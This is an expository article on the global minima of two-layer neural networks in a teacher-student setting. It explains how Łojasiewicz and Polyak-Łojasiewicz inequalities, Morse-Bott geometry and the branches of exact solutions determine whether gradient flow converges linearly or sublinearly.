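# Global minima of two-layer neural networks: the shape of the loss around them and the speed of gradient flow

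## Two-layer networks, targets they can fit, and gradient flow

A two-layer neural network is a function made of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation, to the result. The network's output is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs match a set of examples, and the loss is a number that measures the remaining mismatch.

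A network with more weights than it needs to fit its training examples usually has infinitely many weight settings with zero loss. These settings form lines, planes and curved surfaces in the space of all weights. Some compute the right function on every input, while others match it only at the examples, and training may approach them quickly, slowly or not at all. To study this, theorists generate the examples with a second, fixed network, called the teacher or target. The network being trained is called the student. Using a teacher guarantees that a solution exists and gives a number of neurons that is enough to represent it.

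### The student, the target and the loss

Let the input x have d coordinates. A student of width m, meaning m neurons, computes

g(θ, x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x).

The vector wₖ holds the d input weights of neuron k, the number aₖ is its output weight, and σ is the activation, for example the exponential, tanh, or the ReLU function max(0, z). All the weights together form θ, a point in a space of (d+1)m dimensions.

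The target f* has the same form, with m₀ ≤ m neurons. Its output weights ā₁, ā₂, … are all nonzero, and its input weights w̄₁, w̄₂, … are nonzero and all different. Otherwise, we could delete a target neuron or merge two of them, and m₀ would be larger than the number of neurons the target needs.

Given n sample inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the squared training loss is

L(θ) = Σᵢ (g(θ, xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ))².

*Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (Luo, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) uses this convention. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (Couto, Mourão and colleagues, 2025) divides the sum by 2n instead. Such a constant rescales the loss and the speed of gradient flow, but it does not change the path the parameters follow.

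A zero-loss solution is a setting of θ with L(θ) = 0. It fits every sample, and it is a global minimum because L cannot be negative. An exact solution is a zero-loss solution whose network equals the target on every input. Luo and colleagues call the exact solutions "perfect" global minima and the other zero-loss solutions "imperfect".

A student network can fit every sample without matching the target function everywhere. Suppose the input has one coordinate, the target is eˣ, and the student is a single neuron with exponential activation, which computes a·e^(wx). With one sample at x = 1, the loss is zero whenever a·e^w = e, which holds along the whole curve a = e^(1−w). The point w = 1, a = 1 on this curve gives the target itself, but w = 0, a = e gives a constant function, which equals about 2.72 at x = 2, where the target is about 7.39. A second sample at x = 2 adds the equation a·e^(2w)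 = e², and the only solution to both equations is w = 1, a = 1.

Many papers avoid the question of sample size by studying the population loss, which averages the squared error over a distribution of inputs, most often a standard Gaussian. If the activation is continuous and the distribution covers the entire input space, the population loss is zero at the exact solutions and nowhere else, because a student that differs from the target at one input also differs from it on a surrounding region of positive probability. Theorems about the global minima of the population loss therefore concern only exact solutions, whereas theorems about the training loss must also deal with students that fit the samples but differ from the target elsewhere.

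### Gradient flow and its rates

Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly moves θ a small step against the gradient of the loss: θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), with step size η. Gradient flow is the limit of this process as η shrinks to zero. The parameters then move continuously according to

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

Write rᵢ for the residual g(θ, xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ), the student's error on sample i. In components the flow reads

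daₖ/dt = −2 Σᵢ rᵢ σ(wₖ·xᵢ),  dwₖ/dt = −2aₖ Σᵢ rᵢ σ′(wₖ·xᵢ) xᵢ.

Along any such path dL/dt = −|∇L|², so the loss never rises. But the flow stops wherever the gradient is zero, and this can happen at a positive loss.

Gradient descent takes discrete steps, so its path can differ from that of gradient flow. On the one-dimensional loss ½Sx², a step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηS, so once the curvature S exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, report that for neural networks gradient descent stays close to gradient flow as long as the largest curvature of the loss is below 2/η. In one run, which trained a Vision Transformer (an image-classifying network) with η = 0.01, the curvature reached the threshold of 200 around step 2,900, and the two paths separated from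 there. Results about gradient flow therefore carry over best to training with η small enough to keep the curvature below 2/η.

Time on the flow translates into steps on division by η: a flow time of 100 corresponds to 10,000 steps at η = 0.01.

Convergence is linear when the loss falls at least as fast as C·e^(−ct) for some positive constants C and c, where t is time. The name fits because exponential decay is a straight line on a plot with a logarithmic loss axis. Convergence is sublinear when the loss falls more slowly than any exponential, typically as a power of time. The four curves below all start at a loss of 1.

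| Loss at time t | Time to reach 10⁻⁶ | Time to reach 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−t) | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| (1+t)⁻³ | 99 | 9,999 |
| (1+t)⁻² | 999 | 999,999 |
| (1+t)⁻¹ | 999,999 | about 10¹² |

Squaring the precision doubles the time for the exponential and roughly squares it for the power laws. However, a linear rate guarantees an advantage only in the long run, and the constant c affects how soon that advantage appears. The curve e^(−0.001t) needs a time of about 13,800 to reach 10⁻⁶, far longer than the cubic curve needs, but it reaches 10⁻¹⁵ sooner (about 34,500 against 99,999).

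### The Hessian at zero loss

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the loss curves around a point. For the squared loss it takes a simple form at the bottom. Let J be the Jacobian of the outputs on the samples: a matrix with one row per sample and one column per parameter, whose entries are the derivatives of g(θ, xᵢ). In row i, neuron k contributes the entry σ(wₖ·xᵢ) for its output weight and the d entries of aₖσ′(wₖ·xᵢ)xᵢ for its input weights. With r the vector of residuals, the gradient is 2Jᵀr. Differentiating once more gives

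Hess L = 2JᵀJ + 2 Σᵢ rᵢ Hess g(·, xᵢ).

The paper *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020) gives the same two-part formula for any loss that depends on the parameters through n outputs. At a zero-loss solution every rᵢ is zero, the second part drops out, and

Hess L = 2JᵀJ.

The curvature along any direction v is therefore 2|Jv|², so the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. Its rank is at most n because J has only n rows, so when the student has more parameters than samples, the Hessian has at least (d+1)m − n zero eigenvalues at every zero-loss solution.

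A zero eigenvalue belongs to a direction v with Jv = 0. If the activation is smooth, a small move of size ε along v changes the outputs on the samples only at order ε², and hence the loss only at order ε⁴. The minimum may then lie on a curve of minima tangent to v, or it may be isolated, with a loss that grows more slowly than quadratically along v. The small example above is the first case. Its Hessian at w = 1, a = 1 with the single sample x = 1 has eigenvalues 4e² ≈ 29.6 and 0, and the zero direction is tangent to the curve a = e^(1−w) of zero-loss solutions. The Hessian alone does not distinguish the two cases. For example, u² and u² + v⁴, as functions of u and v, both have Hessian eigenvalues 2 and 0 at the origin, but the first has a whole line of minima and the second has only one. This difference determines whether gradient flow converges linearly.

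Zero eigenvalues can also arise regardless of the number of samples. If two student neurons have the same input weights, their output-weight columns in J are identical, so raising one output weight and lowering the other by the same amount does not change the network's output. If a neuron's output weight is zero, all d of its input-weight columns are zero. A student with the same width as its target can fit it without either arrangement. Couto and colleagues studied that case with the population loss, where the number of samples does not limit the rank, and the Hessian had full rank in all their numerical tests with the error function (a smooth S-shaped activation). For students wider than their target, *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) reports a few large eigenvalues and a vast majority near zero.

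### Two meanings of "overparameterized"

These two sources of flatness come from two different properties, both called overparameterization. Some authors call a student overparameterized when it has surplus neurons (m > m₀). *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) measures this by the ratio m/m₀, and *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) by the difference m − m₀. Other authors mean that the parameters outnumber the samples, (d+1)m > n. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) uses this definition, as do Luo and colleagues, who also include equality.

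A student network can have more parameters than samples without having surplus neurons, and vice versa. For example, a two-neuron student with two-dimensional inputs has six parameters. With a two-neuron target and four samples, it has more parameters than samples but no surplus neurons. With a one-neuron target and a hundred samples, it has a surplus neuron but far fewer parameters than samples. Under the population loss, which amounts to infinitely many samples, a student can have surplus neurons but cannot have more parameters than samples.

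The confusion matters because the two properties affect training differently. Proofs that gradient descent reaches zero loss commonly assume many more parameters than samples, whereas surplus neurons can make convergence much slower. Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, studied ReLU students with all output weights fixed at one, trained on the population loss with Gaussian inputs and a one-neuron target. Earlier work had shown that a one-neuron student converges exponentially. Xu and Du proved that a student with two or more neurons, started from small random weights, converges as t⁻³ and no faster, so a single surplus neuron moves training from the first row of the table above to the second.

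Cooper's theorem describes how the second property affects the set of solutions. For a smooth activation, and after an arbitrarily small change to the sample labels if necessary, the zero-loss solutions, if any exist, form a smooth surface of dimension (d+1)m − n. On this surface the Hessian generically has exactly n positive eigenvalues, and all its zero directions run along the surface. This is the well-behaved case, like u² in the comparison above. But allowing the labels to change limits the theorem here. Labels that come from a small target are special, and after a change to any one of them, no exact solution fits the samples. The theorem therefore describes the typical surface of solutions and can miss what happens at the exact ones.

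### A student with one neuron too many

Luo and colleagues work with an example that is just large enough to show the difficulty. The student has two neurons, exponential activation and two-dimensional input,

g(θ, x) = a₁e^(w₁·x) + a₂e^(w₂·x),

so θ = (a₁, w₁, a₂, w₂) has six coordinates. The target has one neuron, f*(x) = ā·e^(w̄·x), with ā nonzero. The exponential is convenient because e^(w₁·x) and e^(w₂·x) are linearly independent functions whenever w₁ and w₂ differ, so two neurons with different input weights cannot imitate each other or cancel.

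One student neuron is enough to reproduce the target. The other can contribute nothing, or the two can reproduce the target together, and each option gives its own family of exact solutions. With fewer than six samples there are fewer equations than unknowns, so there are generally also solutions that fit the samples but not the target. The loss is zero at all of these solutions, so its value does not distinguish a student that has recovered the target from one that has only matched it at four or five samples.

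If samples-only solutions lie arbitrarily close to every exact solution, a flow that starts very near the target function may still end at a different function. But if some exact solutions have a neighbourhood that contains no samples-only solutions, a flow that starts close enough to one of them must recover the target on all inputs. Which case holds depends on the number of samples, and in this example it changes before the sixth sample.

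The existence of a zero-loss solution does not guarantee that gradient flow reaches it. Şimşek and colleagues trained student networks on a four-neuron target from 50 random starting points. Students with five neurons reached a global minimum from only a fraction of them, while students with 45 neurons did so consistently. Sandbrink and colleagues count a run as successful when its final loss is below 10⁻¹⁸. In their experiments, the share of successful runs falls as the target gains neurons and rises with the input dimension. It also varies considerably between targets of the same size.

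Even for one student and one target, the speed at which gradient flow converges can depend on which exact solution it reaches. In the six-parameter example, Luo and colleagues prove that, given enough samples, flows that end at typical points of some families of exact solutions converge linearly, while a typical flow that ends in another family does not.

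## How the shape of a minimum sets the speed of gradient flow

Gradient flow slows down near a minimum because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. Along the flow, dL/dt = −|∇L|², so the rate of convergence depends on how large the gradient is when the loss is small. A lower bound on the gradient norm in terms of the loss therefore gives a bound on the convergence rate.

### The Łojasiewicz inequality and its rates

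In the 1960s the mathematician Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved such a bound for every analytic function, meaning one that agrees with its Taylor series near each point. For a loss with minimum value zero, the bound holds in some neighbourhood of each zero-loss solution:

|∇L| ≥ c·L^μ, with c > 0 and 1/2 ≤ μ < 1.

Both c and μ can differ from one solution to another. A student with exponential or tanh activation has a training loss that is analytic in the weights, so the inequality applies at any width and any number of samples. ReLU has a kink at zero, so the theorem does not cover it. But Krzysztof Kurdyka extended the inequality to a much larger class of functions in 1998, and *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (Rebjock and Boumal, 2024) notes that most functions met in practice belong to that class.

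Putting the inequality into the equation for the loss gives

dL/dt = −|∇L|² ≤ −c²L^(2μ).

If μ = 1/2, the right side is −c²L, and so L(t) ≤ L(0)·e^(−c²t), a linear rate. If μ > 1/2, dividing by L^(2μ) shows that L^(1−2μ), which rises as the loss falls, grows at a speed of at least (2μ−1)c². Integrating,

L(t) ≤ [L(0)^(1−2μ) + (2μ−1)c²t]^(−1/(2μ−1)),

so L = O(t^(−1/(2μ−1))). Because μ is below 1, the power 1/(2μ−1) always exceeds 1. A flow that converges to a zero-loss solution of an analytic loss therefore always does better than t⁻¹.

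If the inequality holds with one exponent, it also holds with every larger one, because L is below 1 near the minimum and so L^μ shrinks as μ grows. The smallest exponent that works gives the best rate. That exponent cannot be less than 1/2 if the curvature of the loss stays below some constant K, because then |∇L|² ≤ 2KL. If this bound failed, a step of length |∇L|/K against the gradient would bring the loss below zero. The bound also gives dL/dt ≥ −2KL, so gradient flow cannot reduce such a loss faster than exponentially.

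Functions of one variable cover the whole range of exponents, 1/2 ≤ μ < 1. For L = x², the derivative has size 2|x| = 2L^(1/2), so μ = 1/2 and c = 2. The flow x(t) = x(0)e^(−2t) gives L(t) = L(0)e^(−4t), which matches the bound exactly. For L = |x|^p with p > 2, the derivative has size p|x|^(p−1) = p·L^(1−1/p), so μ = 1 − 1/p, and the loss falls as t^(−p/(p−2)).

| Power p of the valley | Exponent μ | Loss at large t | Distance to the minimum |
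|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | e^(−4t) | e^(−2t) |
| 3 | 2/3 | t⁻³ | t⁻¹ |
| 4 | 3/4 | t⁻² | t^(−1/2) |
| 6 | 5/6 | t^(−3/2) | t^(−1/4) |

The t⁻³ rate that Xu and Du proved for ReLU students is thus the rate of a cubic valley. In one variable, a loss with a continuous third derivative cannot have such a valley. If its second derivative vanishes at the minimum, the third must vanish too, since a cubic term would make the loss negative on one side. The function |x|³ has a cubic valley because its third derivative jumps from −6 to 6 at zero. Rebjock and Boumal prove more generally that if a loss has three continuous derivatives and satisfies the inequality with any exponent up to and including 2/3, it also satisfies it with 1/2. For losses this smooth, the inequality therefore gives either an exponential bound or a power of time that decays more slowly than t⁻³.

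### Why the flow settles at one point

Even if the loss keeps falling, the parameters may not converge, because the minima form lines and surfaces and the flow could in principle drift along them forever. Łojasiewicz ruled this out for analytic losses by bounding the length of the path.

Let s be the distance travelled. The flow moves straight against the gradient, so dL/ds = −|∇L| ≤ −cL^μ. It follows that L^(1−μ) falls by at least c(1−μ) for every unit of distance. It cannot fall below zero, so the distance still to travel is at most

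L^(1−μ) / (c(1−μ)).

Absil and Kurdyka (2006), in *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems*, use this bound to show that a flow stays near a zero-loss solution if it starts close enough to it. The inequality holds inside a ball of some small radius ε around the solution. If the flow starts within ε/2 of the centre, at a point where the loss is low enough to make the remaining length less than ε/2, it never reaches the edge of the ball. Because its path has finite length, the flow converges to a single point. The gradient is zero there, so by the inequality the loss is zero too. The flow therefore ends at a zero-loss solution near the original one, though not necessarily at one that reproduces the target on all inputs.

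The length bound also converts a rate for the loss into one for the parameters. The parameters' distance to their limit is at most the length still to travel, which shrinks as t^(−(1−μ)/(2μ−1)) when μ > 1/2. Lam (2026), in *Semistability and asymptotics of geometric flows*, states both bounds in this form and applies them to flows in complex geometry. Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005), in *Convergence of the iterates of descent methods for analytic cost functions*, extended the result that the flow converges to a single point to step-by-step descent algorithms that satisfy certain descent conditions.

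The argument works only when μ < 1. The function L = e^(−x) satisfies the inequality with μ = 1, but its gradient flow x(t) = ln(e^(x(0)) + t) goes to infinity while the loss falls as t⁻¹.

Gradient flow can fail to converge to a point even when the loss has derivatives of every order. Haraux and Jendoubi (2015), in *The convergence problem for dissipative autonomous systems*, give an explicit function on the plane that is zero outside the unit disc and positive inside it. One of its flow lines keeps its angle, in radians, equal to 1/(1−r²), where r is the distance from the centre. By r = 0.99 it has made about 8 turns, and by r = 0.999 about 80. The loss tends to zero, but the line keeps circling and does not converge to any point on the rim. Absil and Kurdyka's example has a line of minima with infinitely many ever-smaller ripples beside it, which slope gently downwards along the line.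 A flow that starts arbitrarily close to a minimum can get caught in a ripple, at positive loss, and follow it to infinity. In both examples the function's Taylor series at its minima is identically zero, and an analytic function with this property would have to be constant.

### Four descriptions of a well-behaved minimum

With μ = 1/2, the Łojasiewicz inequality becomes the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, which Boris Polyak used in 1963 to prove linear rates. It is one of four conditions that optimization theorists use for minima that are not isolated. Let D be the distance from θ to the nearest zero-loss solution and κ a positive constant. Near a given zero-loss solution, the conditions are:

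- PL inequality: |∇L|² ≥ 2κL.
- Error bound: |∇L| ≥ κD.
- Quadratic growth: L ≥ (κ/2)D².
- Morse-Bott: the zero-loss solutions form a smooth surface, and the Hessian on it has curvature at least κ in every direction perpendicular to the surface.

PL implies L(t) ≤ L(0)e^(−2κt). Conversely, if this bound holds from every nearby starting point, comparing the slopes of the two sides at t = 0 shows that PL holds.

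Rebjock and Boumal proved that the four conditions are locally equivalent for every twice continuously differentiable function, even though PL compares two numbers at a point and Morse-Bott describes the geometry of the whole set of minima. Passing from one condition to another may shrink the neighbourhood and lower κ by an arbitrarily small amount. Paul Feehan had already proved in 2020 that PL and Morse-Bott are equivalent for analytic functions.

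Most of the implications have short proofs. Under PL, the length bound holds with μ = 1/2 and c = √(2κ), so a flow reaches a minimum within a distance √(2L/κ) of its starting point. Hence D ≤ √(2L/κ), which is quadratic growth. Quadratic growth implies a curvature of at least κ in directions leading away from the minima, so |∇L| is at least κD up to a small error, which is the error bound. Close to the minima, L is at most about D|∇L|/2, and replacing D by |∇L|/κ gives PL. Morse-Bott implies quadratic growth by a Taylor expansion.

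The remaining step, which is more surprising, is that PL makes the set of minima a smooth surface. The function L = u²v², which violates PL, helps show why. Its minima are the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. At the point (u, 0) the curvature across the axis is 2u², which shrinks to zero towards the crossing. Under PL this cannot happen, because every positive Hessian eigenvalue λ at a minimum is at least κ. A short step of length h along the corresponding eigenvector raises the loss to about λh²/2 and the squared gradient to about λ²h², so PL implies λ ≥ κ. Since eigenvalues vary continuously, none can jump from κ or more to zero between neighbouring minima, and the number r of positive eigenvalues stays constant.

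Near the minimum, setting the r components of the gradient along the curved directions to zero gives r independent equations. By the implicit function theorem, their solutions form a smooth surface, which contains all the nearby minima. Rebjock and Boumal show that under PL the gradient points almost entirely along the curved directions, so where those components are zero, the whole gradient must be zero. By PL the loss is then zero too, so every point on the surface is a minimum.

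Two continuous derivatives are necessary. The function u²v²/(u²+v²) has only one, and it satisfies PL even though its minima form the same cross.

To apply the theorem to a network, one finds the zero-loss solutions near a point and checks whether they form a smooth surface with as many dimensions as the Hessian has zero eigenvalues. The one-neuron student with the single sample x = 1, whose solutions lie on the curve a = e^(1−w), meets this condition. The Hessian's only positive eigenvalue at w = 1 is 29.6, so near that point the loss falls roughly as e^(−59t). Wider students meet the condition at some solutions but not others, which explains the fast and slow families of exact solutions that Luo and colleagues found. The loss is Morse-Bott at almost every point of the fast families and at no point of the slow ones.

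### When PL holds everywhere

All of this concerns a neighbourhood of the minima. Requiring PL on the entire parameter space with a single constant is a much stronger demand. Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026), in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares*, showed how strong. On ordinary Euclidean space, every infinitely differentiable function of this kind has the form

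f = f* + |φ|²,

where f* is its minimum value and φ is a smooth map whose derivative has full rank everywhere. The proof follows each starting point to the end of its gradient flow, and shows that this end-point map splits the space into the set of minima times a flat space of the remaining dimensions.

The set of minima must then be a smooth surface that can shrink continuously to a point within itself. It therefore has only one piece, cannot be a circle or a sphere, and is a single point if it is bounded. If it has the shape of a flat space, a smooth change of coordinates turns f into a sum of squares. In three or more dimensions, the set can also have other shapes.

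The loss of a two-layer network typically does not satisfy PL everywhere. Swapping two neurons of a student leaves its output unchanged. So if a student has exactly as many neurons as its target, at least two, and enough samples to exclude other solutions, its loss has several isolated minima and cannot satisfy PL everywhere. PL also fails for a tanh student of any width, because when all its weights are zero, the gradient is zero but the loss generally is not.

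Sontag (2026), in *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares*, proved that the same structure follows from a weaker condition, in which the PL constant may shrink as the loss grows. In one of his examples of such a function, a control problem, the cost is (1+k²)/(2k) for a positive parameter k, with its minimum at k = 1. For large k the slope approaches 1/2, so the cost falls linearly, by about 1/4 per unit of time. Near k = 1 the second derivative is 1, and the excess cost falls as e^(−2t). The PL condition near the minima thus sets the final rate, but the time the flow takes to reach that region depends on the loss farther away.

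### Fast and slow directions

When the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue in a direction that is not tangent to the set of minima, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality fails and the flow has two time scales. In coordinates along the Hessian's eigenvectors, a coordinate with eigenvalue λ > 0 decays as e^(−λt) to first order, while one with eigenvalue zero moves only through higher-order terms.

The centre manifold theorem makes this precise. A smooth surface, the centre manifold, passes through the minimum tangent to the slow directions. A flow that starts on this surface stays on it while it remains near the minimum, and nearby flows that stay close to the minimum approach the surface exponentially. After a short time the fast coordinates are functions of the slow ones, so only the motion of the slow ones is left to solve.

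Two functions of two variables show what is at stake:

A = (u − v²)² and B = (u − v²)² + v⁴.

Both functions have Hessian eigenvalues 2 and 0 at the origin, with v as the slow direction, and both grow as v⁴ along the v-axis. But the minima of A fill the parabola u = v². The squared gradient norm of A is 4A(1 + 4v²), which is at least 4A, so A satisfies PL everywhere and decays exponentially under gradient flow.

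B has a single minimum, at the origin. Write w = u − v² for the height above the parabola. The flow of B is

dw/dt = −(2 + 8v²)w + 8v⁴,  dv/dt = 4vw − 4v³.

By the first equation, w approaches about 4v⁴ exponentially fast, and this value is tiny compared with v². From then on u ≈ v² and dv/dt ≈ −4v³. This is the flow of a quartic valley, so v² ≈ 1/(8t) and B ≈ 1/(64t²). The fast coordinate u now also falls as 1/(8t), although the loss is steeply curved in its direction.

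Starting from u = v = 0.1, the loss A reaches 10⁻⁸ at about t = 3.2. From the same point, B falls from 0.0082 to about 0.00012 by t = 3 but does not reach 10⁻⁸ until about t = 1,240. Starting with v exactly zero would avoid this slow phase, but almost no starting point has v = 0.

In general, the loss along the floor of the valley determines the rate, and the floor may bend away from the Hessian's flat directions. This floor is Rebjock and Boumal's surface, where the fast components of the gradient vanish. For B it is the parabola u = v². In *Łojasiewicz inequalities and applications*, Colding and Minicozzi (2014) describe how Leon Simon used the same division into fast and flat directions in infinite-dimensional problems. Only finitely many directions are flat in these problems, and Simon reduced each problem to an analytic function of those.

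### Linear rates with tiny constants

Convergence at a linear rate can still be arbitrarily slow. Haraux and Jendoubi point out that L = εx² satisfies the inequality with μ = 1/2 for every ε > 0, but that the best constant in the inequality is 2√ε, so both the constant and the rate tend to zero as ε does.

Such a shallow quadratic is harder to recognize when a quartic term dominates farther from the minimum. The loss x⁴ + 10⁻⁶x² satisfies PL near zero, so its final rate is linear. But gradient flow started at x = 1 follows the t⁻² law until the quadratic term dominates, at a loss of around 10⁻¹². An experiment that stops at 10⁻¹⁰ would show a clean power law. The same thing happens near the crossing in u²v². When the flow ends at (u, 0), the loss eventually decays as e^(−4u²t), which is exponential for every nonzero u but arbitrarily slow as u approaches zero.

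Momentum, which lets each step carry over part of the previous one, reduces the slowdown caused by a small PL constant. *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method for C^2 functions* (Feng and Yuan, 2026) analyses Nesterov's method, a standard form of momentum, near minima that satisfy PL. Let K and κ be the largest and smallest positive eigenvalues of the Hessian at such a minimum. Gradient descent with the best step size multiplies the distance to its limit by about (K−κ)/(K+κ) per step. Feng and Yuan proved that Nesterov's method achieves a factor arbitrarily close to 1 − 2√κ/√(3K+κ), the same as for an isolated minimum with positive curvature in all directions. With K/κ = 10,000, reducing the distance a thousandfold takes gradient descent about 34,500 steps and Nesterov's method about 600.

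The proof needs only two continuous derivatives and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality near the minimum, whereas earlier results of this kind assumed more smoothness or extra geometric structure. The speed-up from momentum is local. A 2023 result had shown that momentum cannot give such a speed-up in general for functions known only to satisfy PL globally and have bounded curvature.

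## The parameters that reproduce the target exactly

The PL inequality holds near a zero-loss solution only if the zero-loss solutions around it form a smooth surface. The parameters that reproduce the target exactly, unlike the other zero-loss solutions, do not depend on which inputs the training set contains. For many activations, they form a finite collection of flat pieces whose dimensions and intersections one can work out by hand.

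### When neurons can cancel

A student is an exact solution if

a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x) − ā₁σ(w̄₁·x) − ā₂σ(w̄₂·x) − … = 0 for every input x.

Neurons with the same input weights can cancel, but two exponential neurons with different input weights cannot. Luo and colleagues identify the analytic activations for which neurons with distinct input weights are always linearly independent, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero everywhere only if every coefficient in the sum is zero. They call these activations generic. An activation is generic if its power series around zero, σ(z) = c₀ + c₁z + c₂z² + …, has a nonzero c₀, infinitely many nonzero even-numbered coefficients and infinitely many nonzero odd-numbered ones. The exponential is generic, since its coefficients are 1/j!.

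To prove this, suppose that α₁σ(w₁·x) + … + αᵣσ(wᵣ·x) is zero for all x, with distinct input weights. Choose a direction e in which the numbers pₖ = wₖ·e all differ. Almost every direction works, because pₖ equals pⱼ only if e is perpendicular to wₖ − wⱼ. Along the inputs x = εe, with ε small, the sum becomes a power series in ε, and the coefficient of εʲ is

cⱼ(α₁p₁ʲ + … + αᵣpᵣʲ).

A power series that vanishes for all small ε has only zero coefficients. So the bracket is zero for every j with cⱼ ≠ 0.

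Let p₁ have the largest absolute value, divide the bracket by p₁ʲ and let j grow. Every term with a smaller |p| tends to zero. If no other neuron has the same |p|, only α₁ remains, so α₁ = 0. Otherwise exactly one other neuron has the same |p|, with p₂ = −p₁, and α₁ + (−1)ʲα₂ must tend to zero. Large even values of j give α₁ + α₂ = 0 and large odd values give α₁ − α₂ = 0, so both coefficients are zero. Removing these neurons and repeating the argument shows that the coefficient of every neuron with p ≠ 0 is zero. If one of the p's is zero, its neuron is the only one left, and the equation for j = 0 shows that its coefficient is zero.

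Every part of the condition is necessary. If c₀ = 0, a neuron with zero input weights outputs zero whatever its output weight. If only finitely many odd coefficients are nonzero, σ(z) − σ(−z) is a polynomial. Polynomials of bounded degree form a finite-dimensional space, so the neurons in enough pairs with opposite input weights are linearly dependent. The same argument applies to σ(z) + σ(−z) if only finitely many even coefficients are nonzero.

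Tanh, the sigmoid 1/(1+e^(−z)) and softplus, ln(1+e^z), fail the test for this reason. But Luo and colleagues show that for any analytic activation that is not a polynomial, neurons with distinct, nonzero input weights are still independent as long as no two of the weight vectors are opposite. Replacing σ(z) with σ(z+ε), which gives every neuron the same fixed bias, also produces a generic activation for almost every ε. Linear and quadratic activations fail more severely, and their solution sets are quite different.

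### What surplus neurons can do

By linear independence, the total coefficient of each distinct input weight vector in the equation above must be zero. The student neurons that share the input weights of target neuron j must therefore have output weights that sum to āⱼ, and there must be at least one such neuron because āⱼ is not zero. In any other group of student neurons with the same input weights, the output weights must sum to zero.

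Every target neuron thus appears in the student, and the surplus neurons have few options. They can split a target neuron, so that several student neurons share its input weights and divide its output weight among them. A surplus neuron can also be idle, with output weight zero and arbitrary input weights. Or several of them can form a cancelling group, in which they share input weights that the target does not use and their output weights add up to zero. With one-dimensional input, for example, the student

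5eˣ − 2eˣ + 7e⁴ˣ − 7e⁴ˣ + 0·e⁹ˣ

splits the target 3eˣ between two neurons, with a cancelling pair and an idle neuron left over.

An idle neuron is simply a cancelling group of size one, which makes it easy to count dimensions. Fix the grouping, and suppose the student has r distinct input weight vectors. There are r groups, m₀ of them at target neurons. In a group of size s, the output weights have a prescribed sum, which leaves s − 1 of them free. Over all groups this gives m − r free numbers. The input weights of the m₀ target groups are fixed, while each of the other r − m₀ groups can take its shared input weights anywhere in d-dimensional space. The grouping therefore gives a flat piece, or branch, of dimension

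(m − r) + (r − m₀)d.

Each additional distinct weight vector removes one free output weight and adds d free input weights. For one-dimensional input, every branch therefore has dimension m − m₀. For larger d, branches with many idle neurons have much higher dimension than the others. For example, a student with ten neurons and 20 inputs has 210 parameters. If the target has four neurons, the branch has dimension 6 when all six surplus neurons split target neurons and 120 when all six are idle. For a student with several outputs, each output weight becomes a vector, and the term m − r is multiplied by the number of outputs.

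Şimşek and colleagues had proved the same classification for the population loss, with the same condition on σ, and checked it on trained networks. They used the sum of softplus and a rescaled sigmoid as a generic activation, a target of four neurons, and 1,681 training inputs on a two-dimensional grid. All 50 students of width ten reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of their 500 hidden neurons was either a copy of a target neuron or a member of a group whose output weights added up to zero. There were 34 idle neurons and 54 neurons in cancelling pairs, so training found the less obvious arrangements too. Removing all these redundant neurons after training doesn't change the network's output.

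### Branches of two- and three-neuron students

In the running example, a two-neuron student with two-dimensional input learns the target ā·e^(w̄·x). In coordinates (a₁, w₁, a₂, w₂), its exact solutions are

- the line (a, w̄, ā − a, w̄), where a is any number, which splits the target neuron;
- the plane (ā, w̄, 0, w), where w is any vector except w̄, which leaves neuron 2 idle;
- the plane (0, w, ā, w̄), again without w = w̄, which leaves neuron 1 idle.

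Each plane is missing the point where the two neurons have the same input weights, because that point belongs to the line. The line is perpendicular to both planes. It meets the plane with neuron 2 idle at the point (ā, w̄, 0, w̄) and the plane with neuron 1 idle at the point (0, w̄, ā, w̄). The planes don't intersect, because neuron 1 has output weight ā on one and zero on the other. Any path of exact solutions from one plane to the other must therefore include the segment of the line between the two meeting points.

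The exact solutions do not form a smooth surface at the two crossings. So once there are enough samples to rule out other zero-loss solutions nearby, the loss cannot satisfy the PL inequality at either point.

With a third student neuron, there are ten branches of four types. The table gives their dimensions. Each type has one branch for every way of assigning its roles to the neurons.

| Arrangement of the three neurons | Distinct input weights | Dimension | Dimension for d = 2 | Branches |
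|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three split the target neuron | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Two split it, one is idle | 2 | 1 + d | 3 | 3 |
| One copies it, two cancel | 2 | 1 + d | 3 | 3 |
| One copies it, two are idle | 3 | 2d | 4 | 3 |

The branch on which all three neurons split the target is the plane a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = ā. The three lines in this plane where an output weight is zero form a triangle. At each corner, one neuron has output weight ā and the other two have output weight zero. The other branches meet the plane where the input weights of their idle or cancelling neurons equal w̄. A branch with one idle neuron meets it along one of the three lines, and a branch with a cancelling pair meets it along a line through a corner, parallel to the opposite side. A branch with two idle neurons meets it at a corner, so branches of all four types meet there.

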